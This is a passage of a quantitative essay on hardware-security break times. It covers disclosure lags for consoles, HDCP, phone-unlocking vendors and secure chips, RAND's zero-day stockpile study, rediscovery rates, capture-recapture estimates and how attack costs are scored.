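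A flaw is harder to keep private when several groups know about it, because the first to publish ends the secret for all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has a 5 percent chance of publishing in any month, independently of the others. A single group would keep the flaw private for 20 months on average. With four groups, the chance that at least one publishes in a given month is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5 percent, and the average falls to about 5.4 months. The Switch groups were not independent because they were watching each other, which probably shortened the lag further.

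The same facts suggest that the lag may have been longer than 88 days. fail0verflow called the flaw so obvious that multiple people had already found it. If at least three groups with public profiles found it, others who never publish may have found it too, perhaps before January. fail0verflow also insisted that it was first, but it gets credit for being first, and outsiders can't easily check the claim. Its report to Google is better evidence because a second party received it.

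### A Switch finding held for 33 months

After the 2018 break, Nintendo rebuilt part of the console's protection around a separate security processor, also designed by Nvidia. Two hackers broke that processor in February 2019, after a combined 300 to 400 hours of work that month. They published the break 33 months later, on 19 November 2021, in *Je Ne Sais Quoi* (hexkyz and SciresM, 2021). In the meantime, they used it to recover new keys from a Nintendo update that had fixed every software flaw they knew of. Nintendo could not fix the flaw behind this break because it was in the hardware.

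Neither of them was selling a product, so a long lag can happen without a company or government keeping secrets. Publishing also takes work that hobbyists may put off. fail0verflow admitted that its members were procrastinators, and it had not finished its write-up when the Tegra flaw leaked.

Only the finders themselves attest to the February 2019 date. It also belongs to a repaired design, which the coding rule lists and times separately, so it does not change the Switch's time to first break. But hexkyz and SciresM also recall a December 2017 talk in which three other hackers explained how they had defeated the console's security. If that talk counts as a public demonstration, the Switch lasted 9 months, not the 10 to 21 in the console data. Using the latest possible dates, the median for the 17 consoles would still be 25 months.

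### Ferguson's withheld paper

Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which encrypts video sent from a player to a screen. A central authority issues secret keys to each licensed device. Anyone with the authority's master key can decrypt any film or create devices that genuine ones accept.

In August 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson announced that he could recover the master key but would not publish his method. Ferguson (2001) wrote in *Censorship in action* that an experienced computer specialist would need about two weeks, four computers and 50 HDCP displays. He worked in Amsterdam but often travelled to the United States, where the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits distributing technology that gets round copy protection. A lawyer had advised him that he might be sued or prosecuted if he published his paper. In a declaration for an American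 court case, Ferguson (2001) said that he had told a workshop's organisers on 8 August that they would not receive the paper.

Ferguson predicted that someone would eventually repeat his work and might post the master key online. In September 2010 someone posted the key. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* left open whether it was genuine, but Intel confirmed within days that it was.

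Ferguson's paper does not count as a private break. The coding rule requires someone to make a device do what the restriction forbids, and Ferguson described a method but never said that he had used it to recover the key. The 109 months from August 2001 to September 2010 are therefore not recorded as a disclosure lag.

The weakness was also public. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001), presented at a workshop that November, showed that the keys from 40 devices would be enough to read protected video. Crosby counted at least four independent discoveries. When Ferguson made his declaration, one had been public for three months and another for three weeks. Crosby said his own took 20 minutes and used 40-year-old mathematics.

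HDCP had a published weakness for nine years before its master key became public. Somebody may have recovered the key in 2001 and used it quietly, or nobody may have recovered it until 2010, so the lag between recovery and publication could be anywhere from zero to about nine years. A press report quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) said that using the key required custom hardware, so it was more likely to help makers of illicit devices than ordinary film pirates. Such makers would have had little reason to share it.

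Fear of the law can also keep breaks from being found. Crosby wrote that he did not expect to analyse any more such schemes while the law stood. Ferguson's finding is on record because he protested in public. A researcher who took the same legal advice and said nothing would have left no evidence.

### Phone-unlocking companies

Some companies profit from breaks they never publish. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, and Grayshift, an American one now part of Magnet Forensics, sell police forces equipment for getting into locked phones. Phone locks count as hardware restrictions because the phone's chips limit what whoever is holding it can do, in this case the police.

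The companies keep their lists of phones they can open confidential, but parts have leaked. Cellebrite's tables dated April 2024 marked locked iPhones running iOS 17.4, released the month before, as "In Research". Cellebrite could open two older models running versions 17.1 to 17.3.1 and promised support for newer models soon. A table for Grayshift's product, GrayKey, leaked in November 2024. It listed partial access to the iPhone 16, on sale since September, when the phone ran the first releases of iOS 18, but no access when it ran test versions of iOS 18.1.

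Screenshots of a Cellebrite briefing followed in October 2025. They listed Google's Pixel 6 to Pixel 9 as accessible when running Google's own software. They listed phones running GrapheneOS, a version of Android with stronger security, as accessible only if the owner had not updated since late 2022.

Such documents are unusually useful for estimating time to break because they record one attacker's failures as well as its successes. The iOS 17.4 entry, for example, is a right-censored observation, showing that the version had resisted Cellebrite for about one month but not whether other attackers had broken it. The documents are also sales material, and "partial" access may mean much less than a buyer would hope.

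These tables are less useful for measuring lags. Neither company identifies the flaws it uses, so outsiders can't match an entry to a later patch or publication. A product can also lose access to new software and regain it through a different flaw, and each flaw has its own lag.

Investigators found out more about one Cellebrite exploit, which used flaws that had not yet been fixed on Android phones. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that the Serbian authorities had used a Cellebrite product with this exploit on a student activist's phone on 25 December 2024. Amnesty had first found traces of the exploit in mid-2024, in a case outside Serbia, and Google issued a fix for one of the flaws in February 2025. The lag was therefore at least about seven months. Cellebrite must have developed the exploit before it was first used on a phone, but nobody outside the company knows how long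 before.

### EUCLEAK

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on secure chips made by Infineon. Someone with laboratory equipment and physical access to a chip could use its electromagnetic emissions to work out a secret key. Affected products included the YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to their accounts. The flaw had been in Infineon's software library for about 14 years and went unnoticed in about 80 high-level security certifications.

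NinjaLab had informed the manufacturers by April 2024, so the lag was at least four months. At the other extreme, someone could have found the flaw soon after Infineon introduced it and used it for almost 14 years. There is no known case of earlier use, but a copied key works like the original, so a careful attacker could have left little for the owner to notice.

How much reassurance this silence provides can be calculated. Let u be the probability, before looking for evidence, that someone used the flaw privately, and d the probability that such use would have come to light by now. If nothing has come to light, the probability of private use becomes

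u(1 − d) / (1 − ud)

Suppose there was a 2 percent chance each year that some group would find the flaw and use it. The probability that this happened within 14 years is then u = 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or 25 percent. If secret use had only a 5 percent chance of being exposed, the absence of evidence lowers that probability from 25 to 24 percent. With an 80 percent chance of exposure, it would fall to 6 percent. These inputs are guesses, but they show why we can neither demonstrate nor rule out earlier use of EUCLEAK.

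Pay-television piracy is closer to the 80 percent case, because pirates have to sell cards to many people to make money, and some of those cards reach the broadcaster. A clean record is therefore much stronger evidence that a restriction held when attackers can profit only by selling to the public than when a single attacker can benefit from one copied key.

### The recorded lags

The next table gives the lag for each case, with the standing of the evidence for the private break.

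| Restriction | Earliest evidence of a private break | Public date | Lag | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoStar card | Late 1997 | 1998 if counterfeit cards count; Dec 2000 for the posting | About a year at most, or about 3 years; none if pirates were first | Break admitted at trial; date from a press report; jury rejected the claim that NDS made the posting |
| Canal+ card | 1998 or early 1999 | Mar 1999 | A few weeks to 15 months, if any | Alleged; never tried |
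| HDCP master key | None; method known by 2001 | Sept 2010 | 0 to about 9 years | No evidence of earlier use |
| Xbox 360 | 16 Nov 2006 | 30 Dec 2006 | At least 44 days | Finders' account |
| Tegra X1 in the Switch | By 25 Jan 2018 | 23 Apr 2018 | At least 88 days | Finders' account, with a report to Google |
| Switch security processor | Feb 2019 | Nov 2021 | 33 months | Finders' account |
| Phones in leaked Cellebrite and GrayKey tables | Apr 2024 to Oct 2025 | No matching publication identified | Unknown | Companies' own documents |
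| Android phones opened by Cellebrite's exploit | Mid-2024 | Feb 2025 | At least 7 months | Forensic traces |
| Infineon chips (EUCLEAK) | By Apr 2024 | Sept 2024 | At least 4 months, at most about 14 years | Finder's account; earlier use unknown |

Five rows have a reasonably firm date at both ends: the Xbox 360, the Tegra X1, the Switch's security processor, the Android exploit and EUCLEAK. Their median lag is between four and five months. This is not a reliable estimate of how long a break typically stays private, because four of the five come from people who chose to publish. Those lags partly measure how long the finders gave a manufacturer to respond, or how long they took to write up their work. The fifth, the Android exploit, is on the list because Amnesty happened to examine phones it had been used on.

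A private break can enter the table only after somebody exposes it, so the table over-represents breaks whose holders wanted credit, fell out with a competitor or made a mistake. Suppose 100 private breaks began ten years ago. Researchers held 30 of them and published them all within a year. Companies and governments held the other 70, each with a 2 percent chance of being exposed each year. After ten years, the public knows of all 30 from the first group and about 13 from the second, while the other 57 are still private. About 73 percent of the known breaks became public within a year, compared with only 31 percent of all 100.

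Recent cases bias the lags downward, just as recent devices biased the times in Steil's table, because a private break made in early 2024 could have a lag of at most about three years by December 2026. Lawsuits may bias the lags upward, since companies are more likely to spend years in court over a break that cost them tens of millions of dollars. A better sample would start from a private collection of exploits and follow each one forward, as researchers at the policy institute RAND did for software.

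## Correcting break dates for delayed disclosure

People can break a restriction without disclosing it, so the date of a public break is only an upper bound on the date of the first break, and "unbroken" means only that nobody has shown a break in public.

An analyst can account for delayed disclosure by recoding each case as interval-censored. The PlayStation 3's break time then changes from 45 months to somewhere between 0 and 45 months. The Xbox Series had no public break at 64 months, so its break could come at any age or never, and the case adds no information.

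Recoding alone gives a useless estimate. Every interval now starts at launch, and the shortest, for the Wii, ends after a month. The data are therefore perfectly consistent with every console having been privately broken in its first month, and a standard estimator will return that result. To do better, the analyst needs a lower bound for each break date.

A lower bound on a device's age at first break can come from evidence that capable attackers were still failing at a known date, such as the leaked tables of the phone-unlocking companies, or from an assumption about the disclosure lag. If no break stays private for longer than L, a public break at age P means that the first break came between ages P − L and P, and a device with no public break at age c was still unbroken at age c − L. If L is two years, the PlayStation 3 was first broken between 21 and 45 months, and the Xbox Series is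 right-censored at 40 months instead of 64.

### Turnbull's estimator with five cases

Turnbull's method estimates a survival function from intervals like these. The five restrictions below are invented, with ages in years.

| Restriction | Last age at which it certainly held | Public break | Interval for the first break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 to 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
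| D | 4 | 10 | 4 to 10 |
| E | 8 | None by 11 | After 8 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Put all the starting and ending ages in order, and keep each stretch that runs from a start to an end with no other start or end inside it. Here these are 0 to 2, 4 to 6 and 8 to 10. The best-fitting curve never has to fall anywhere else.
2. Give each stretch the same probability, here one third.
3. Divide each restriction among the stretches that lie inside its interval, in proportion to their current probabilities. A belongs entirely to the first stretch, C to the second and E to the third. B is split equally between the first two, and D between the last two. The totals are 1.5, 2 and 1.5 restrictions.
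4. Divide the totals by five to get new probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The second round gives 28.6, 42.9 and 28.6 percent, and the estimates converge to 27.6, 44.7 and 27.6. This leaves an estimated 72 percent of restrictions unbroken at age two and 28 percent at age six. A Kaplan-Meier calculation that treats the public dates as the break dates gives 80 and 40 percent. The correction moves the median from exactly six years to between four and six, and the method can't narrow it further.

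The method also puts E's break between ages 8 and 10, although nobody has shown a break of E. It does so because D may have been broken between those ages, and placing E's break there too makes the data as a whole more probable. With so few cases, the end of the curve depends heavily on such chance overlaps.

### RAND's study of a private stockpile

The best measurement of how long private breaks stay private comes from software. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the records of a group that finds software flaws and writes exploits, programs that use a flaw to get into a system. They gave the group the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The exploits relied on zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws with no publicly released fix.

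The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. An exploit's birth date was the day BUSBY found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and its death date was the day an outsider made the flaw public. Three analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and other sources for 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They counted a flaw as public even if someone had described it online as an ordinary bug.

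By March 2016, 40 percent of the exploits relied on flaws that had become public, and 38 percent on flaws that were still secret. The other 22 percent either no longer worked on current versions because the maker had rewritten the code, or had an uncertain status.

Unlike a sample drawn from lawsuits and leaks, this one includes flaws that never came to light. Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a birth date and were clearly either public or still secret. Outsiders had made 63 of these public. For the Kaplan-Meier calculation, Ablon and Bogart treated the other 64 as right-censored in March 2016.

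A quarter of the exploits had become public by 1.51 years and half by 5.07 years (95 percent interval 3.71 to 7.55), while a quarter were still not public after 9.53 years. The survival curve never reached zero, so estimating the mean required an assumption about the unobserved part. Assuming a constant hazard gave a mean of 6.9 years, with an interval of 5.4 to 8.8. This model implies quartiles of 2.0, 4.8 and 9.6 years, close to those observed, but somewhat underestimates early disclosures.

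Two exclusions probably make the estimate too short. BUSBY withheld 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent ones, because of current operations, and Ablon and Bogart left out 13 secret exploits for products that their makers had abandoned. Two other exclusions make the estimate too long. The analysis omits seven exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders. The flaws they used became public after about 1.4 years on average. It also omits eight exploits that BUSBY itself disclosed, in some cases because it expected somebody else to find the flaw soon.

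### The 5.7 percent figure

The study is also often cited for its estimate that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile each year. That rate is too low to use as the hazard of disclosure, because a constant rate at that level would mean an average life of about 17 years, not 6.9.

The two figures come from different calculations. Ablon explained the steps in a conference talk also titled *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. The analyst divides the 14 years into intervals, finds the share of the stockpile that became public in each one, discards those exploits and carries the rest forward. The published rate is the median of these shares, so the share was at least that high in half of the years. The standard deviation of the shares was 6.8 percentage points. This stockpile also included exploits of uncertain status, which the survival analysis left out.

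The result is 0.87 percent for a 90-day interval but 40 percent for the whole 14 years. The survival curve is better for correcting break dates. Assuming a constant hazard, it implies that about 13.5 percent of private exploits become public within a year.

### How far the result carries over

All 207 exploits came from one anonymous group, and nobody outside the project can check the data. The vulnerability-tracking company Risk Based Security objected to this secrecy in a critique published by Flashpoint. It also pointed out that RAND probably knew when outsiders had disclosed a flaw but not when they had found it. This is a serious problem for estimating how quickly a rival finds the same flaw, but it matters much less for the disclosure lag, which ends with publication.

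Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted a much shorter average lifetime from Logan Brown, the head of Exodus Intelligence, a company that sells zero-days. In his experience, exploits lasted about one year on average, with a range from one month to three years. Under RAND's constant-hazard model, about 65 percent of exploits would last more than three years.

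Part of the gap may come from what each side counted. Someone recalling how long exploits lasted will tend to think of those that have ended, and in RAND's data the flaws that became public often did so within the first year. According to Ablon and Bogart, Exodus also announced in 2016 that it would disclose the flaws it found 90 days after telling the maker, which would shorten the exploit lifetimes it sees. But Brown may also be right that disclosures and fixes had become much more common in the five years before he spoke, which a 14-year average would partly hide.

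Another objection, noted by Clary (2017) in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, is that RAND could observe only public disclosure, while critics of government stockpiles mainly worry about rival states that also work in secret. The public rate could overstate how often rival agencies find the same flaws, if they search in different places, or understate it, if they use the same methods. Ablon and Bogart themselves called it a weak assumption that public and private groups behave alike. Secret discovery also affects hardware estimates. A lag measured from BUSBY's discovery is a minimum, because another group may have had the flaw first.

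A device can also have several exploitable flaws, and the first one to become public ends the lag for the whole restriction. Suppose private groups hold four flaws in a device, each with an average life of 6.9 years. If the flaws become public independently at constant rates, the first does so after an average of 6.9/4, or about 1.7 years. Outsiders may also break the device through a fifth flaw that the private groups never noticed. RAND's mean therefore probably overstates the lag for a restriction with many weaknesses.

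It is harder to say which way the difference between software and hardware affects the lag. Software changes often, and a rewrite can remove a flaw before anyone discloses it. A flaw in a chip stays for as long as people use the chip, which gives the public more time to find it. But some attacks on chips need a laboratory, so fewer people are looking. The longest firmly dated lag among the hardware cases was 33 months, for the Switch's security processor, but it ended because the finders chose to publish.

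### How often two people find the same flaw

Private breaks would come to light sooner if people often found the same flaws independently. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) measured how often this happens, using reports of serious flaws in four software products. They counted a rediscovery when a second party reported the same flaw, and usually stopped counting when the maker released a fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that.

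Herr and colleagues changed their estimate several times. According to Flashpoint, the first version used more than 4,300 flaws and put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent within a year. In that version, they also combined their rates with an estimate of the US National Security Agency (NSA) stockpile, and suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws the government had kept secret and others had rediscovered. The revised paper dropped this calculation because there is no good public evidence of what the agency's flaws are like.

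Critics had found a more basic error in the data on Google's Chrome browser. Many of the reports its bug database labelled as duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a 2017 conference talk by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, gave an overall rate of 10.1 percent. After checking the Chrome duplicates by hand, Herr, Schneier and Morris settled on 12.7 percent in October, or 340 of 2,679 flaws.

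| Software | Rate in the conference talk | Rate in the October revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 17.1% | 14.0% |
| Android | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (an encryption library) | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| All four | 10.1% | 12.7% |

The rate for Chrome rose by three quarters between the two versions while the rate for Firefox fell, so the estimates depend heavily on how researchers identify duplicates. Missing records also affect them. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's own list names only one of them.

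Herr and colleagues contrasted their rates with RAND's and called the gap striking. The gap looks much smaller if we compare their 12.7 percent with the 13.5 percent a year from RAND's survival model instead of the 5.7 percent. Some of this agreement is coincidence, because the studies measured different things. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so rediscovery doesn't continue at that pace for years. Flaws that people report to makers may also be easier to find than those a specialist group keeps secret. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its rediscovery rate was 16.9 percent for the most serious flaws and 28.1 percent for the next level down.

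No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to follow a private stockpile as RAND did, but rediscovery appears to have become much more common in software. In *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, Rudra (1 December 2026) reported new rules for flaws in the Linux kernel. Flaws found with AI are now handled publicly from the start, because AI tools find the same ones so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* described maintainers as overwhelmed by the number of reports.

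*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives the closest thing to a recent overlap figure. It reports that OpenAI's model found and patched nearly 1,000 security flaws in the kernel, and that people were publicly discussing a third of them. If this means that others had found those flaws independently, the overlap is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7 percent. But some of that discussion may have followed OpenAI's own reports. In either case, lags measured between 2002 and 2016 are probably too long for software that AI tools can examine today. It is much less clear whether the same is true of attacks that require physical work on a chip.

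### Estimating what nobody has reported

Overlap between two groups can also indicate how much both have missed. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark n₁ fish, release them, and later catch n₂ fish, of which m carry a mark. If the second catch is independent of the first, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole lake:

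m / n₂ = n₁ / N, so N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two teams search a product and find 30 and 20 flaws, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 30 × 20 / 6, or 100 flaws. Together the teams have found 44, which leaves 56 that neither has seen.

The same formula can estimate how many restrictions capable attackers can break. In a hypothetical frame of 40 restrictions, 24 have a public break. A leaked document then shows that a company can break 10 of the 40, including 8 of the 24. The estimate is 24 × 10 / 8, or 30 breakable restrictions, six of which are among the 16 with no public break. The company has broken two of those six, and the other four may be open to attack without anyone having broken them yet. Two to six of the 16 apparent survivors, or 13 to 38 percent, would therefore be privately broken.

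RAND's data don't include a count of all public flaws in the same products, so the full calculation isn't possible. But outsiders had disclosed 75 of BUSBY's 207 flaws, or 36 percent. If the two searches were independent, the public had found roughly 36 percent of all flaws of that kind by 2016.

The weakest assumption is that teams find flaws independently. Attackers read the same papers, use the same tools and start with the same easy targets, so they find the same flaws more often than they would by chance. Suppose a product has 20 easy flaws, which each of two teams finds with probability 0.8, and 80 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.05. Each team will find about 20 flaws, with about 13 in common. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31 flaws, when there are really 100. Together the teams will have found about 27, so an analyst would conclude that about four remain unknown,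 when the true number is about 73.

Shared methods therefore make m too large and N too small, so the product looks safer than it is. This bias may be growing if many attackers now rely on the same few AI models. But Ablon and Bogart suggested that private groups may look for different flaws than public researchers do, which would make m too small and N too large. Unrecorded duplicates have the same effect. If the records included only 3 of the 6 common flaws in the first example, the estimate would double to 200. For hardware restrictions, the bias from shared methods seems more likely to dominate, because attackers tend to concentrate on well-known products and the weaknesses that earlier attacks revealed.

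### How sensitive the estimates are

The table below subtracts a fixed lag of one, three or seven years from each of the 17 consoles' public break dates, using the latest possible date where the public date is uncertain. One year is Brown's average for software, seven years is close to RAND's, and three years is a value in between. If the result falls before a console's launch, the console counts as broken on launch day.

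| Lag | Median time to first break | Unbroken after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 months | 24% |
| 1 year | 13 months | 16% |
| 3 years | Launch day | 8% |
| 7 years | Launch day | 6% |

The lower two rows are not believable for consoles, because they would mean that somebody had privately broken at least nine of the 17 on the day they went on sale. Hackers publicly broke most of these machines too soon after release for a lag of several years to have been typical. A long lag is a more realistic concern for restrictions that last for years without a public break.

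The consoles also include only one apparent survivor, the Xbox Series, so they can't show how the estimates change if some survivors were privately broken. A made-up set of 40 restrictions that all went on sale 12 years ago can show this. Hackers publicly broke two of them at the end of each year, so 24 are broken and 16 have no public break. Going by the public record alone, the median time to break is 10 years and 40 percent are unbroken.

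The next table changes both assumptions. The lag applies to the 24 public breaks, and the columns add breaks that their holders have never disclosed, spread over time in the same way as the others. The entries are median times to break, rounded up to whole years.

| Lag for the public breaks | No survivors privately broken (40% unbroken) | 25% of survivors privately broken (30% unbroken) | 50% of survivors privately broken (20% unbroken) |
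|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 1 year | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 years | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 years | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Within these ranges, the lag affects the median more than undisclosed breaks do. Even if half the survivors were privately broken, the median would fall by only two years, while a seven-year lag would lower it by seven. The share unbroken depends only on the columns.

The combinations in the table are not equally plausible, because a long lag also hides recent breaks. If attackers have kept breaking two restrictions a year in private, a one-year lag means that 2 of the 16 apparent survivors have already been broken. With a three-year lag the number is 6, which leaves 25 percent of the 40 unbroken. With a seven-year lag it is 14, which leaves 5 percent. The bottom-left entry, which assumes a seven-year lag and no hidden breaks among the survivors, would be correct only if attackers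 had privately broken no restrictions in the past seven years.

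## Working out what a break cost

Steil's table shows how long each device lasted but not what anyone spent on breaking it. The available cost figures are hard to compare because "cost to break" can mean the price of the equipment, the total cost of the first break, the cost of repeating it on another device, or the amount a buyer would pay for the method.

### Adding up a first break

First-break cost is everything spent to achieve the first break:

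first-break cost = w × h + E + D + F

Here h is the number of hours the successful team worked, including its own dead ends, and w is the cost of an hour. E is the cost of equipment, D is the value of devices destroyed during the work, and F is what other people spent on failed attempts.

The two hackers who broke the Switch's security processor in 2019 reported 300 to 400 hours of work, one of the few labour figures on record. The example below uses the middle of that range, and all its other numbers are assumptions.

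| Term | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 350 hours at $100 | $35,000 |
| Equipment | Bought second-hand | $2,000 |
| Devices destroyed | Two consoles at $300 | $600 |
| Failed attempts by others | Three teams, 100 hours each at $100 | $30,000 |
| Total | | $67,600 |

A headline that counted only the equipment would put the cost at $2,000, or 3 percent of the total. Hobbyists working unpaid in the evenings would spend $2,600. The $2,600 figure is the right one for judging whether a hobbyist could afford the attack, but a company that had to pay its staff would need a budget closer to the total.

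The estimate includes F, even though the successful team never paid it, because nobody who starts such a project knows whether it will succeed. If each project costs $50,000 and one in five succeeds, the average cost per success is $250,000, although each successful team will report $50,000.

The per-device cost, c, is the cost of repeating a known break on one more device. The total cost of unlocking N devices is the first-break cost plus N × c. If the first break costs $67,600 and c is $20, the average cost per device is $67,620 for one device, about $88 for 1,000 and less than $21 for 100,000. An attacker who needs only one device cares mostly about the cost of the first break, unless someone else has already published a break. For a seller of piracy tools, c matters much more.

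### How the smart-card industry scores attacks

Companies that certify smart cards have had to estimate the effort a break takes for years. They use Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation, with a scoring method from the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). A laboratory attacks the card and gives points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, access to samples, and equipment the attack requires. It also gives points for the use of special samples that are open to the attacker or contain known secrets.

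The laboratory scores each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card. These are the points for time and expertise:

| Factor | Level | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Time | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Time | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Time | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Time | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Time | Over four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |
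| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |

Suppose an expert needs six weeks to find an attack, and a proficient technician can then repeat it in two days. Finding the attack scores 5 points for time and 5 for expertise, and repeating it scores 4 for time and 2 for expertise. That makes 16 points before counting the other factors. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, a product with a total of 15 or less gets no rating. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists attackers with "basic" potential, 21 to 24 "enhanced-basic", and 25 to 30 "moderate".

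The smart-card industry separates finding an attack from repeating it, though Common Criteria itself does not. It does this because a bank that issues cards faces a different risk once someone has posted a script for the attack online. The method therefore assumes that a different person repeats the attack, with full instructions from whoever found it. The Joint Interpretation Library calls this a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

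The second phase, repeating the attack, scores zero if the first attack exposes a master key that all the cards share. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the version for the European Union's certification scheme, has the same rule. In the example above, a shared key would cut the score for time and expertise from 16 to 10. A shared key also makes slower attacks worthwhile. An attack that takes a week is useless if each card has its own key and the issuer cancels lost cards within days, but a year may be acceptable for a system-wide key.

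The scores are an imperfect measure of cost. Laboratories rate only the shortest route to a successful attack, which leaves out the time they spent on dead ends. Once the certification bodies decide that a new type of attack is mature, the work of developing it no longer counts toward the score, so the same card can score lower than before. The card's developer can also dispute a score before certification, so the final score is partly negotiated.

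Points also don't convert into dollars. They behave roughly like logarithms. Going from a day to a week, for example, multiplies the time by seven and adds one point. Adding the points for time and expertise is therefore similar to multiplying hours by a wage, which correctly gives the labor cost. But adding points for equipment is like multiplying the labor cost by the price of the equipment, whereas a real budget adds the two.

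### Cost figures for the two Xboxes and for secure enclaves

The historical record offers nothing as systematic. The most quoted figures each cover a small part of the cost.

| Attack | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | Under $200 | Equipment |
| Xbox One | 100,000 to millions of trials | Automated machine runs |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | One hardware module |
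| WireTap (2025) | 45 minutes | Extracting one server's key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 and three minutes | Equipment, and time at one server |

The first figure is for the early Xbox hack by Andrew "bunnie" Huang, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Domke's estimate covers a custom circuit board, some chips that Huang had received as free samples, and a programmable board he had used before. Domke added in the comments on *Playstation 3 Hacking* that Huang had destroyed one console out of curiosity, which the hack didn't require. Another commenter remembered the equipment as expensive and supplied by the university.

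Both could be right, because borrowed equipment costs its user nothing but would cost a lot for someone who had to buy it. Neither commenter counted labour. Even 100 hours of Huang's time, at $50 an hour, would have cost $5,000, 25 times Domke's figure for the equipment.

The published figures for the Xbox One, which went unbroken for 12 years, describe machine time. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Gaasedelen's automated equipment restarted the console between about 100,000 and several million times. Finding settings that worked took millions of runs, and after that about one try in 10,000 succeeded.

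If each try takes five seconds, which is an assumption, three million tuning runs would keep one console busy for about 174 days, or five consoles for about 35 days. With the right settings, a success would take 10,000 tries on average, or about 14 hours. A 95 percent chance of success would take about 30,000 tries, or 42 hours. If the settings carry over to other consoles, breaking each one would take a day or two of unattended running, plus the work of modifying the console.

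The electricity for all this would be cheap. The main expense was presumably the skilled work of reverse-engineering the console and building the equipment, but there is no published estimate of that work in hours or money. Semiconductor Engineering says only that repeating such work is far beyond most development teams.

Battering RAM was one of the physical attacks on secure enclaves in autumn 2025. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind it, said the attack's custom-built module cost less than 50 euros. That price excludes the server, the researchers' salaries and what they had learned from BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024.

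WireTap also used second-hand electronics and extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. This is the time per device with a working tool, and it does not include the time taken to develop the tool. The same is true of the three minutes that Schneier gives for TEE.fail.

Six researchers from two universities and a company produced TEE.fail. They have published the equipment cost but not their hours. If each spent two full-time months on it, at $10,000 a month, labour would have cost $120,000, and equipment would have been less than 1 percent of the total. The equipment cost is still useful to know, because at $1,000 it no longer keeps hobbyists out. Chuang and colleagues were answering operators who had argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive hardware. The researchers regard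 the earlier figure of $170,000 as a large overestimate, so the difference between the two prices does not mean that the equipment became 170 times cheaper in five years.

The cost of access is missing from all three headlines, and it depends on who the attacker is. TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and control of the core of its operating system, as Schneier notes. A company that owns the server has both for free. An outsider might have to bribe an employee or break into a data centre, which would cost far more than $1,000. Some services responded to the attack by checking that a server is in a known, secure facility, which makes access more expensive without changing the chip.

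A single key can also give an attacker more than access to one server. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen attestation key to make machines with no protection pass as genuine. In another test, they extracted the master key of Secret, a blockchain network, from one machine. Every participating server holds the same key, so this exposed the whole network, and repeating the attack would score zero under the smart-card method.

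The chipmakers will not make these attacks more expensive soon. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, and Intel has said that an update cannot repair the memory encryption in its current processors.

### Why published costs are low

Researchers usually publish the cost of an attack when it is impressively low. Unmitigated Risk, a computer security blog, has a timeline of secure-enclave history with 11 entries for vulnerabilities between 2017 and March 2026, starting with the early attacks on Intel's SGX. Only the entry for TEE.fail mentions a cost. Researchers whose attack needed $300,000 of laboratory time would have little reason to add up the cost, because it would make a weaker headline.

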